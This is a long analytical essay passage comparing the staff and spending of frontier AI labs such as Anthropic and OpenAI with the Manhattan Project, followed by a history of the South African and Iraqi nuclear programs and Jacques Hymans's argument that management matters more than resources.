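Another way to estimate how many people built a model is to count the authors on its paper. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has 29. Two of them, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the system. If 29 people can do work that important, it seems plausible that a few hundred could build a general-purpose model.

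AlphaFold2 does only one kind of task, though. Reports on general-purpose models tend to have many more authors, usually hundreds, and Google's reports on its Gemini models have listed more than a thousand.

These lists can overstate or understate the labor behind a model. Some labs credit nearly everyone who worked on a model, including people who spent only a few weeks on it, so a long list may represent fewer person-years than it seems to. Others leave out the contractors who wrote training examples and the cloud engineers who kept the machines running. AlphaFold2's short list also omits the scientists who spent decades experimentally determining the protein structures used to train the system.

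Author lists also go out of date. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 AlphaFold2 authors had left DeepMind by August 2026. The evidence may be getting scarcer too. Nolan writes that DeepMind introduced a tougher review process and a six-month embargo for some of its strategically sensitive AI papers, a change the Financial Times first reported in April 2025.

### A lab beside Los Alamos

The bomb designers at Los Alamos are the closest counterpart to the people who design and train models at an AI lab. Los Alamos had perhaps 4,000 people in late 1945, including support staff, so the comparable figure for an AI lab is its whole staff except salespeople.

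Nobody outside Anthropic knows exactly how many of its staff work outside go-to-market roles. Those roles rose from 17% to 31% of its job openings in a year. If their share of existing staff is in that range, between 3,700 and 4,400 people do other work. The same calculation for OpenAI, using a range of 18% to 28% and a probably outdated headcount of 4,500, gives 3,200 to 3,700. DeepMind's headcount needs little adjustment because Google's sales organization handles distribution for Gemini. DeepMind has 5,600 people, about 40% more than the staff of Los Alamos.

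AI labs are not small compared with Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. A leading AI lab has about as many people, and several such labs are at work at once. The 20,900 technical staff in Zeki's count are about five times the number of employees and soldiers at Los Alamos. Because the companies compete, they must repeat a good deal of one another's work. The combined total therefore overstates the staff needed for a single model, but it does measure how much skilled labor the field has drawn in.

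Someone who thinks the labs are small could still cite OpenAI's size in 2023. When it released GPT-4 that year, OpenAI had less than a tenth as many staff as Los Alamos, even counting its product and office staff. If so few people were enough then, perhaps OpenAI hired most of its later staff only because it could afford them.

Headcounts alone do not show how many people a leading model requires. Some of the staff that labs have added sell and support products, which a bomb laboratory never had to do. Others run experiments or build the software that keeps very large training runs going, and models as capable as those of 2026 may well have required their work. Separating the two groups would require knowing how many person-years went into each model, which labs do not usually disclose. The size of the smallest staff that ever produced a leading model is good evidence of how many people that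 model needed, but weaker evidence of how many the next one will need.

### What the payroll leaves out

An AI lab looks tiny only when compared with the other 97% of the Manhattan Project's workforce, most of whom built or ran the plants. The main objection to the view is therefore that the project's headcount covers nearly every stage of the work, while a lab's covers only the last.

Much of Anthropic's spending is outside its payroll. In the first half of 2026, it spent $3.15 billion on personnel and $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried 2026) reports that the company has also made $637 billion in computing commitments. These cover several years and total about $120 million per employee. OpenAI already expected to spend more on computing than on staff in 2022, when it had only a few hundred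 employees. It projected costs of $416 million for computing and data and $89 million for staff that year, according to a press report that You and colleagues include in their records.

Part of what a lab spends on computing goes to wages at other companies. Those people work on frontier AI in much the same sense that DuPont's construction crews worked on the bomb, but the lab's headcount excludes them. If the Manhattan Project's headcount also excluded contractors' employees, it would have been roughly the same as Anthropic's.

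High revenue per employee does not show that the labs achieve more with fewer people. Anthropic took in $6.6 million per employee in the year to September 2026, which places it second in Fried's comparison of ten large American technology and media companies, between Nvidia at $7.2 million and Supermicro at $5.6 million. Nvidia has other companies manufacture its chips, and Supermicro builds servers around chips that it buys. All three rely on other companies' factories for the most expensive part of what they sell. Their revenue per employee is high at least partly because those companies employ the factory workers.

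A good reply to this objection is that an AI lab can order its chips, or rent them already installed and running, while nobody sold fissile material. The lab's founders don't have to recruit, house and direct tens of thousands of people, as the United States did at Oak Ridge. Buying does take some staff, but far fewer than the Manhattan Project needed for construction. In March 2026, Anthropic was advertising for a mechanical engineer to direct cooling designs produced by outside firms, someone to coordinate with the companies delivering its data centers, and lawyers for three roles negotiating data-center contracts.

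The reply succeeds, but it supports only the narrower claim that a sponsor with a great deal of money can enter frontier AI by building a small organization. It does not show that frontier AI takes little labor, because people elsewhere still have to make the chips and build the power plants.

The labs' small size also depends on their suppliers' willingness to keep selling. Fried reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing through 2029, but either side can cancel the deal with 90 days' notice. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing, invest in it and compete with it. The government owned Hanford, so General Groves did not face this risk there. A lab that lost its suppliers, or wanted to stop relying on them, would have to do more of the work itself. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development are a small step toward that, and they will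 add to its headcount even if designing a chip takes no more people than before.

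## The view that frontier AI is already the larger effort

Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on its staff in the first half of 2026 and nearly $14 billion on everything else. People who consider frontier AI a larger effort than the Manhattan Project look mainly at the $14 billion. They consider payroll a poor measure of a lab's effort, because most of its money pays for things other companies build and run.

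The best-known version of this argument is from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that AI investment could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027, about ten times his estimate of what the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program would cost at their peaks in today's economy. His forecast has held up well. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers will approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026. But these figures cover a whole industry, so a fair comparison with a single program like the Manhattan Project has to start with one lab.

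### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic reported in its October 2026 share filing that it took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, fourteen times as much as a year earlier, and made an operating loss of $693 million (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Its operating expenses were therefore about $17 billion.

| Expense, January–June 2026 | $ billions | Share of total |
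|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | 8.95 | 53% |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | 3.17 | 19% |
| Personnel | 3.15 | 19% |
| Everything else | 1.71 | 10% |
| Total | 16.98 | 100% |

Compute cost almost three times as much as staff. Franzen's adjusted figures imply that about $2.3 billion of the $17 billion was non-cash expenses, in the form of stock-based pay and charitable contributions.

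The same accounts show a net loss of $80.7 billion. About $72.4 billion of that came from increases in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar instruments as Anthropic became more valuable, not from spending on AI, so the net loss is not a useful measure of the effort.

Some of the compute went to serving customers rather than creating models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion for the half-year. If all of that was compute, about $6.5 billion remained for experiments, training runs and any use of the models that Anthropic records elsewhere. Kahn also puts computing for research and development at $9.7 billion, but that exceeds Anthropic's total spending on compute, so it probably includes researchers' pay.

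Anthropic's costs then doubled. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Expenses were therefore about $17.5 billion, more than in the previous two quarters combined. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts, and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Its total compute bill for the quarter was $9.86 billion, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

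Operating expenses for the three quarters from January through September 2026 total about $34.5 billion. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, which is over $30 billion after inflation. A company with 5,300 employees therefore spent about as much in nine months as the United States spent on the entire wartime project. This is the strongest evidence for the view because it doesn't depend on assumptions about the rest of the industry.

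### What it means to rent the equipment

Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, which Tully (2026) found surprisingly small in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. By capital spending alone, Anthropic would look like a modest software company, whereas the Manhattan Project spent almost three-quarters of its money on plant.

This is because other companies buy the equipment and rent it to Anthropic, which counts the rent as an operating expense. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) points out that the assets then sit on the suppliers' balance sheets, and that Anthropic's promise to pay allows those suppliers to borrow. Sometimes that promise is not enough. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes how Google and the chip company Broadcom agree to absorb part of the lenders'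 losses if Anthropic stops paying, which makes the loans cheaper. Both companies gain when more of Google's AI chips (TPUs) go into use.

Renting also changes when the cost appears. One equipment lease commits Anthropic to about $125.2 billion of rent over five years, excluding interest, or $25 billion a year on average. A buyer of the same equipment would pay most of the price at the start. So while a lab is growing quickly, its yearly expenses are well below the value of what other companies are building for it. The Manhattan Project's accounts had much less of this lag because the government paid for its factories during construction. Rent also includes the owner's profit, which raises a lab's expenses, but the lag probably matters more for a company whose compute bill rose 77% in a single quarter.

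Anthropic is also taking on more of the role of a data center owner. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a strategy called Anthropic Direct, in which Anthropic leases chips itself and places them in data centers that partners find, power and manage for it. The first of these began operating in 2026. According to Tully, chips and related equipment make up around 80% of a data center's cost, so whoever pays for them covers most of the cost of the facility. Anthropic expects capital spending and leases to make up a growing share of its computing budget.

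Some of Anthropic's power and data-center contracts run for 20 years. Some require it to pay for capacity it doesn't use and to cover fuel costs with no upper limit. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data-center provider's contract to buy power. A tenant that carries these risks is in much the same position as an owner, so it would be odd to exclude the buildings from Anthropic's effort because another company owns them.

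### Why the commitments range from $542 billion to $901 billion

Anthropic's purchase commitments are far larger than anything it has spent so far. Reports of the total vary widely, in large part because the October filing left it blank and reporters and investors worked out their own figures.

Global Data Center Hub separates several figures for Anthropic's spending commitments. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Agreements that it made or amended after June added about $245 billion of minimum obligations. Anthropic also estimated that it would take another $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU computing between 2028 and 2031, but it did not include this estimate in its table of commitments. These categories overlap, so adding them up gives the wrong total.

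Two of the widely quoted totals came from newsletters. Parekh's *AI* (2026) used a draft of the filing, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) used the public version. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave its own total on November 2 and raised it slightly on November 10.

| Total | Reported by | What it includes |
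|---|---|---|
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of deals, plus the estimate for 2028–2031 |
| $630 billion | Tully | Seven contracts for computing services and equipment leases |
| $637 billion | Fried | A total from Tomasz Tunguz, an investor at Theory Ventures |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases |
| $750 billion | Parekh | Signed deals, plus up to $150 billion still in negotiation |
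| Roughly $800 billion | Mowshowitz | A rounded total for compute |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | Anthropic's own total for purchases and leases, November 2 |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same total, updated November 10 |

Tully and Tunguz probably counted much the same contracts, since their totals differ by only about 1%. Forlini dates the $417 billion of deals to the end of 2025, which cannot be right because Global Data Center Hub's figures for that date total about $105 billion at most ($54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of unstarted leases). Anthropic took on the great majority of its obligations during 2026.

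Some contracts bind Anthropic more firmly than others. Tully found that 70% of the $630 billion, or $441 billion, was non-cancellable. The SpaceX deal, worth up to $120.5 billion, probably accounts for most of the rest, because either side can cancel it. Tully's percentage does not apply to the $900.9 billion, which covers a different set of contracts.

The terms are clearer for the three largest cloud companies. Sean lists minimum payments totaling $276.2 billion: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. If Anthropic uses less of Google's or Amazon's capacity than it promised, it must pay the difference. But the cloud companies have to deliver the capacity. Anthropic can cancel any block of computing that Microsoft fails to provide, and Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from others was running late.

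The payment schedule matters more for this comparison than the total, because the $900.9 billion covers nineteen years of future payments, while the Manhattan Project spent its $2 billion in a few years. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Total payments should reach $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

The $70.7 billion is a better guide to Anthropic's future spending. It is almost twice the company's annualized compute spending in the third quarter. Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and it can pay next year's bill even if its revenue stops growing. Whether it can pay its bills in the 2030s depends on its customers, most of whom have made no long-term commitments to it.

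### OpenAI, and labs that spend much less

OpenAI has not published accounts like Anthropic's, but the press has reported its results. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which implies costs of about $21 billion. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion and loss of $10.1 billion imply costs of about $17 billion.

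Companies usually leave stock-based pay and certain one-off charges out of "adjusted" results, so OpenAI's full costs were probably higher. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 15% in the third quarter implies adjusted costs of $14.4 billion, which is a fairer figure to compare with OpenAI's. OpenAI's adjusted costs were about 45% higher than Anthropic's, while its revenue was much lower.

The real gap may be wider because the companies record sales differently. Anthropic counts the full price of what it sells through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20. A lab that counts the full price records $100 of revenue and $20 of expense, while a lab that counts only its share records $80 of revenue and no expense. Anthropic's spending therefore looks larger than it would if the company counted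 only its share.

Most of OpenAI's money also goes to compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI president Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. At that rate, OpenAI would spend $2 billion, the cost of the Manhattan Project in unadjusted dollars, roughly every two weeks.

Other developers spend far less. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that publishes its models for anyone to download, put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million in its December 2024 technical report. It priced 2.8 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour and left out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek does not publish a full budget.

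Two other Chinese labs, Z.ai and MiniMax, disclosed their accounts when they listed shares in Hong Kong. Z.ai spent about $300 million on research and development in 2024, and MiniMax about $190 million. Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the first half of 2026 was about sixty times Z.ai's 2024 research budget, though Z.ai's spending has surely grown since then. Mistral, the leading French lab, raised €1.7 billion (about $2 billion) from investors in September 2025. This is the most it could spend from that round, not a yearly budget, and it would have covered about six weeks of Anthropic's compute at the early 2026 rate.

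Labs with small budgets, such as DeepSeek, cast some doubt on the claim that frontier AI requires more money than the bomb did. Epoch AI judges open models like DeepSeek's to be not too far behind the best. These labs can learn from the leaders' published methods and avoid some of their failed experiments, so their budgets don't show what it would have cost to get there first. But the small budgets do suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic spend a good part of their money on staying a few months ahead and serving an enormous number of customers. The Manhattan Project also spent heavily on speed, so its budget was larger than the minimum cost of building a bomb.

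### The companies that own the data centers

Most of the capital spending missing from the labs' accounts appears in those of the large technology companies. For 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). These plans total as much as $740 billion.

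Alphabet and Meta have their own frontier labs, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. Amazon and Microsoft also develop models, but they matter here chiefly because they rent computing capacity to other labs. Their spending is partly a response to commitments like Anthropic's. Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion commitment equals about 19% of the work that Amazon's cloud business had under contract but had not yet delivered at the end of September.

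Supporters of this view argue that a lab's own accounts understate the effort. Anthropic reports $482 million of capital spending and Amazon reports more than $200 billion, but some of Amazon's spending goes toward building the machines that Anthropic rents. A count based only on the lab's accounts misses part of that cost until the rent is due.

It is difficult to decide how much capital spending to count toward frontier AI, because the total covers everything lasting that a company buys, including Amazon's warehouses. Even the data centers serve banks, retailers and governments as well as AI labs.

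### How much of the world's compute the labs use

The main objection to using industry totals comes from Epoch AI, which estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs) together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If so, at least half of that compute was used for something other than frontier AI.

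The estimate is based on a count of chips, converted into the equivalent of Nvidia's H100. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Newly sold chips take time to install, so about 16 million were running if installation took three months, or about 12 million if it took six.

OpenAI had disclosed that its data centers could draw 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16 billion cloud bill for 2025 gives a similar result. OpenAI therefore had between 11% and 14% of the world total, depending on how long chips take to install. Anthropic probably had a million or more and xAI 600,000 to 700,000, so the three companies together had roughly 20% to 30%.

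The share of compute used for frontier AI is harder to estimate at Google and Meta. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but it says that roughly half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. Some of that half serves companies using Google's Gemini models, which arguably counts as frontier AI. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 it used about half of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI's first guess is that the frontier labs at Google and Meta together used about 15% of the world total, but it calls all these estimates more tentative than its usual work.

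The objection is sound, so neither the whole $740 billion nor the whole trillion can be attributed to frontier labs. But it is based on the labs' share of the chips running at the end of 2025, and their share of new equipment is larger. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple their compute in 2026 while the world total triples. If the two labs started with 20 of the world's 100 units of compute, they would have 80 of 300 a year later, which means they would have taken 60 of the 200 new units, or 30%. If they started with 15 units, the low end of Epoch AI's range, they would have taken 45 of the 200, or about 23%.

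Those shares of nearly $1 trillion in annual spending suggest that other companies are building roughly $225 billion to $300 billion of equipment a year for OpenAI and Anthropic. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the two labs' computing costs as much per unit as everyone else's, and because some of this year's money pays for buildings that will not hold chips until later. It is several times what the labs are paying in rent, as one would expect, because rent spreads the cost over many years.

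If the labs keep growing faster than the industry, the objection will weaken. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which two labs start with a fifth of the world's compute and grow a third faster than everyone else. They have about two-fifths after two and a half years and four-fifths after five. Epoch AI does not treat this as a forecast, because the industry may be unable to build so much. Some of the labs' growth also comes from taking over each other's machines. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, but this adds nothing to the leading labs' combined total.

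### One lab, the leading labs and the industry

How far AI has passed the Manhattan Project depends on which of three levels the comparison uses. All amounts below are in current dollars.

| Level | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| One lab | Anthropic's operating expenses, January–September 2026 | $34.5 billion |
| One lab | OpenAI's adjusted costs, April–September 2026 | About $38 billion |
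| Leading labs | Adjusted costs of Anthropic and OpenAI in the third quarter, as a yearly rate | About $140 billion |
| Leading labs | Equipment that other companies are building for those two labs | $225–300 billion a year |
| Industry | Planned capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | Up to $740 billion |
| Industry | Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers | Nearly $1 trillion a year |

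A single lab is the closest match to the Manhattan Project, since each is one organization with its own leaders and plans. By this comparison, the AI effort is already larger, though not by a huge margin after adjusting for inflation. Anthropic spent as much in about nine months as the project did in total, and OpenAI did so in less than six.

*The leading labs together* spend several times as much, and the table understates the total because Google and Meta do not publish separate budgets for their labs. Much of this money pays for competing teams to solve the same problems. The Manhattan Project also paid for parallel methods, but one general could shut down a plant once another worked better, and nobody has that power over OpenAI and Anthropic.

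*The industry* figure is behind Aschenbrenner's trillion dollars, and it produces the most dramatic comparisons. It measures worldwide investment in AI of every kind, including the systems that rank posts on Instagram. It overstates the effort to build frontier models by at least a factor of two, if the labs' share of spending is similar to their share of the chips running at the end of 2025.

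## The view that size says little about what a program can achieve

People who doubt that a program's size is a good guide to what it can achieve usually start from contrasts like the one between Iraq and South Africa. Between 1981 and 1991, Iraq put thousands of scientists and billions of dollars into a nuclear weapons program and never built a bomb. Over roughly the same period, South Africa built several bombs with a few hundred people at its weapons site.

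People who hold this view consider the Manhattan Project an unusual case. Its leaders were the first to try to build a bomb and were racing to finish during a war. Leaders of later programs knew that a bomb was possible and could pick one method instead of paying for several. If small programs succeeded and a large one failed, headcounts and budgets are poor predictors of what a program can achieve, whether AI labs are much smaller or much larger than weapons programs.

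The best evidence for this view is *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, by the political scientist Jacques Hymans. He compared 17 countries that made a definite decision to seek a bomb, taking most of his dates from a dataset by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way. For countries that succeeded, he measured the time from that decision to the first successful nuclear test, or to the first usable weapons if the country skipped the test. For countries that failed, he measured the time until they gave up.

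| Country | Project began | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 3 | Success |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 4 | Success |
| Britain | 1946 | 6 | Success |
| France | 1954 | 6 | Success |
| China | 1955 | 9 | Success |
| Israel | 1958 | 15 | Success, never officially acknowledged |
| India | 1964 | 10 | Success, with an officially "peaceful" explosive |
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | Abandoned |
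| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | Success |
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | Success, later dismantled |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | Success |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | Abandoned after the 1991 Gulf War |

Of the other five, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil and Syria gave up, and Iran's outcome was still open when Hymans wrote. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, taking seven to eight years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded, taking 17 years on average.

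Most specialists had expected nuclear weapons to become easier to build. The economist Thomas Schelling predicted in 1976 that within 10 or 15 years even comparatively non-industrial countries would not find it difficult to make nuclear bombs. In 2009 Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, veterans of the American nuclear program, wrote that any well-industrialized country with enough determination could build one in less than three years. Only the United States has done it in about three. Most of the countries that started after 1970 did worse, even though they had already run a research reactor for years and so had more knowledge and experience than the Americans had in 1942.

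### Staff and money in three later programs

Dates are easier to establish than staff or cost. Israel has never officially acknowledged its nuclear weapons, and North Korea publishes no accounts.

South Africa and Iraq are unusually well documented because international inspectors examined both programs after they ended. David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, drew partly on information from Armscor, the state arms company that made most of South Africa's weapons. The University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007) traced what became of the former staff, and the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2001) gives a figure for the enrichment plant. The cost of South Africa's program comes from a 1995 conference talk by Waldo Stumpf, who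 headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. The usual figures for Iraq come from *Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program*, by two former inspectors, Davis and Kay.

| Program | Size | What the figure covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 600,000 people | Total used to make the bomb, with no breakdown | Estimates seen by Wellerstein |
| South Africa | 100 people in the early 1980s, 300 in 1989 | The weapons site, including administration and security | Albright, partly from the program itself |
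| South Africa | 70 people in the early 1980s, 230 in 1989 | The weapons program, without indirect staff elsewhere | University of Pretoria |
| South Africa | About 400 people, 1970–1993 | Everyone ever directly involved in weapons work | University of Pretoria estimate |
| South Africa | 250 people | The pilot enrichment plant | Nuclear Weapon Archive |
| South Africa | Under 680 million rand, about $200 million | The program's total cost | Stumpf, the program's own figure |
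| Iraq | 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers | Weapon design and production of fissile material | Inspectors' estimate |
| Iraq | $5–10 billion, 1981–1991 | Equipment and personnel | Inspectors' estimate |

South Africa's weapons site and enrichment plant together had about 550 people at the end of the 1980s. Iraq's program had 20,000 workers, making it 36 to 49 times as large, depending on whether that figure includes the scientists.

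Only the Soviet Union later ran a program as large as the American one. The estimate of 600,000 people for the Soviet program is close to the Manhattan Project's 610,000 hires through 1946. As Wellerstein notes, the Soviet population was about 170 million, so the program involved roughly one person in 280, compared with one in 250 in the United States. He suspects that fewer Soviet workers were free to quit, in which case a similar total would mean more people working at any one time.

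The two totals may not cover the same work. The Soviet Union had to open uranium mines at home and in Eastern Europe, while the Manhattan Project bought much of its ore and did not count the miners. If the Soviet estimate includes mining, the two programs were less alike than they seem.

The Soviet program is evidence against treating the Manhattan Project's size as an anomaly. Soviet leaders knew that a bomb would work, and their spies had supplied details of the American design, yet they still seem to have needed hundreds of thousands of people to build one in four years. Stolen designs save scientists a good deal of time, but people still have to build and run the plants.

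### South Africa

South Africa began studying nuclear explosives around 1970, officially for use in mining and construction. In 1974 Prime Minister John Vorster approved the development of a device and an underground test site. A division of the Atomic Energy Board, the government's nuclear research body, did the work with about 70 people on average. According to J.W. de Villiers, who probably led the program in those years, only three engineers worked on the early design studies.

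By mid-1977 the board had a complete device but no fissile material to put in it. The enrichment plant had only just begun full operation, and it did not produce enough uranium for one bomb until the second half of 1979. Hiring more weapon designers would not have brought that date forward, because the slow step was producing fissile material, which had also absorbed most of the Manhattan Project's money.

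In August 1977 the Soviet Union noticed preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert and alerted the United States. South Africa abandoned the site under pressure from foreign governments. In *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, Kelley (2020) writes that this embarrassment led the government to hand the program to Armscor. Kelley had worked on American nuclear weapons and was the only member of the 1993 inspection team with clearance to examine South Africa's designs.

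In his account, the change of management solved one problem and created others. Armscor's mechanical and aerospace engineers understood reliability and security but not physics. They excluded the scientists who had designed the first device, and those scientists lost interest in secret work that was bad for their careers. The armed forces took little part and did not specify how powerful the bombs should be. Because of a safety defect in the design, Armscor delivered no usable weapon from 1982 to 1988, while South Africa was fighting in Angola.

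Stumpf gave the program's own, more flattering account, in which devices followed one another "at an orderly pace" of less than one a year. Kelley found instead that Armscor finished most of the usable weapons in 1988 and 1989. Albright dates the first one that met Armscor's standards to August 1987, which is closer to Kelley's version. Kelley had also examined the designs himself and, unlike Stumpf, had no record of his own to defend.

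South Africa's government decided in 1985 to stop at seven devices. Armscor and the Atomic Energy Board completed six, one of which was suitable only for an underground test, and a new government began dismantling them in 1990. Nobody had found much military use for them, and a South African colleague told Kelley that "they did it because they could."

South Africa's nuclear weapons program took little labor. The University of Pretoria estimates that it employed an average of 70 people in the 1970s and 150 in the 1980s, or about 2,000 person-years by the end of 1989. If the enrichment plant employed 250 people for the 13 years it ran, that adds about 3,250. The total of roughly 5,200 person-years is about one forty-fourth of the labor used in the wartime Manhattan Project and close to what Anthropic's own staff had put in by September 2026.

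But this total leaves out the people who spent the 1960s developing the enrichment process, the workers who built the plant and the miners who produced the uranium. South Africa was already a major uranium producer because its mines extracted it along with other minerals. The United States had supplied a research reactor, and South African staff had trained in Europe and America. The weapons staff also had the support of a large arms industry, as they made up only about 1% of Armscor's 26,248 employees in 1989. A country without any of these advantages could not have run the program with so few people.

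The reported cost probably covers much more than the weapons site. Albright puts the site's annual budget at about 10 million rand in the early 1980s and 20 to 25 million by the end. If the budget rose steadily between 1981 and 1989, spending would have totaled about 160 million rand. New laboratories and improvements to the old building cost another 36 million. Together that is less than a third of Stumpf's ceiling of 680 million, and enrichment probably accounts for most of the rest.

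Stumpf converted the total at the 1995 exchange rate, when a rand was worth less than 30 US cents, down from more than a dollar in 1980. Converting each year's spending at that year's rate would therefore give a figure well above $200 million, though still far below Iraq's.

South Africa's aims were also modest. Its engineers used a simple design from the 1940s, and at its peak the program could produce only one or two weapons a year. Stumpf named modest technical goals as one reason the work was within reach of a reasonably advanced industrial country. The small staff is good evidence of what it takes for a country with a nuclear industry to make a handful of crude weapons slowly, but not of how many people the Manhattan Project needed.

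### Iraq

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad, to prevent an Iraqi nuclear weapons program, but the program expanded afterward. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses new Iraqi sources to argue that the raid set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before, while forcing Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* also doubts that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by much. In Reiter's summary, quoted by the think tank CNAS (2012), the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after the raid.

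Many accounts repeat these numbers, but most seem to rely on one early estimate. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Kay gave the figures of 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers to a US Senate committee in October 1991, only a few months into the inspections. The first cost estimate was about $5 billion, and later ones doubled it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives the same range of $5 billion to $10 billion for uranium enrichment alone, whereas Davis and Kay meant it to cover the whole program. The Iraqi figures therefore show only the rough scale of the effort. Even if the staff figures are double the true number, Iraq's program still had many times as many people as South Africa's.

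By most accounts, Iraq used these people badly. The physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar ran much of the work in the 1980s. The political scientist Gaurav Kampani describes his management as authoritarian in McAllister, Chase and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (2013), a debate about Hymans's book. Jafar insisted on a technique he had chosen himself over a proven one, and he limited what his teams could tell one another. In 1987 Hussein Kamel, President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, took control and began interfering much more heavily.

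Specialists disagree about how close Iraq came to building a nuclear weapon. *Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program* estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* judges that Iraq would probably have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait in 1990. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that Iraq was on the threshold of a weapon, despite "gross inefficiencies". Hymans concludes that Saddam was never close before 1991.

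If the inspectors were right, Iraq is a poor example of a large program that failed. By Hymans's method of counting, a bomb in 1995 would have taken 13 years, less than Israel or Pakistan needed. Iraq lost a war nine years into its program, and the cease-fire terms let inspectors dismantle it. North Korea had no bomb after nine years either, but it counts as a success because nobody stopped its program.

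The comparison with South Africa still holds after this correction, but it is weaker. South Africa had its first device after five years, while Iraq, with dozens of times as many staff, had none after nine. Kelley, who inspected both countries, thinks South Africa achieved far more with its meager resources than Iraq did with its oil money. Iraq's large staff did not make its program fast, though it might eventually have built a device.

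### Hymans's case for management

Hymans argues that management quality explains these differences better than resources do. A bomb program needs many skilled people to do difficult work carefully for years. In his view, leaders cannot get such work through orders and threats, because professional pride largely motivates scientists and engineers.

In his view, good management means giving technical workers ample resources, letting them control how they do their work, and winning their commitment to the project, usually by appealing to national pride. Bad management means political interference, such as a ruler setting impossible deadlines or replacing a competent engineer with a loyal one.

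Hymans traces the difference to how a country is governed. Where officials follow settled rules and institutions limit what leaders can do, a ruler cannot easily interfere in a laboratory. He calls such states "legal-rational", a term from the sociologist Max Weber. In "neo-patrimonial" states, power depends on personal ties to the ruler, and little protects scientists from interference. Most of the countries that sought a bomb after 1970 were nearer to the neo-patrimonial end. That would explain why success became rarer even as nuclear science became easier to learn.

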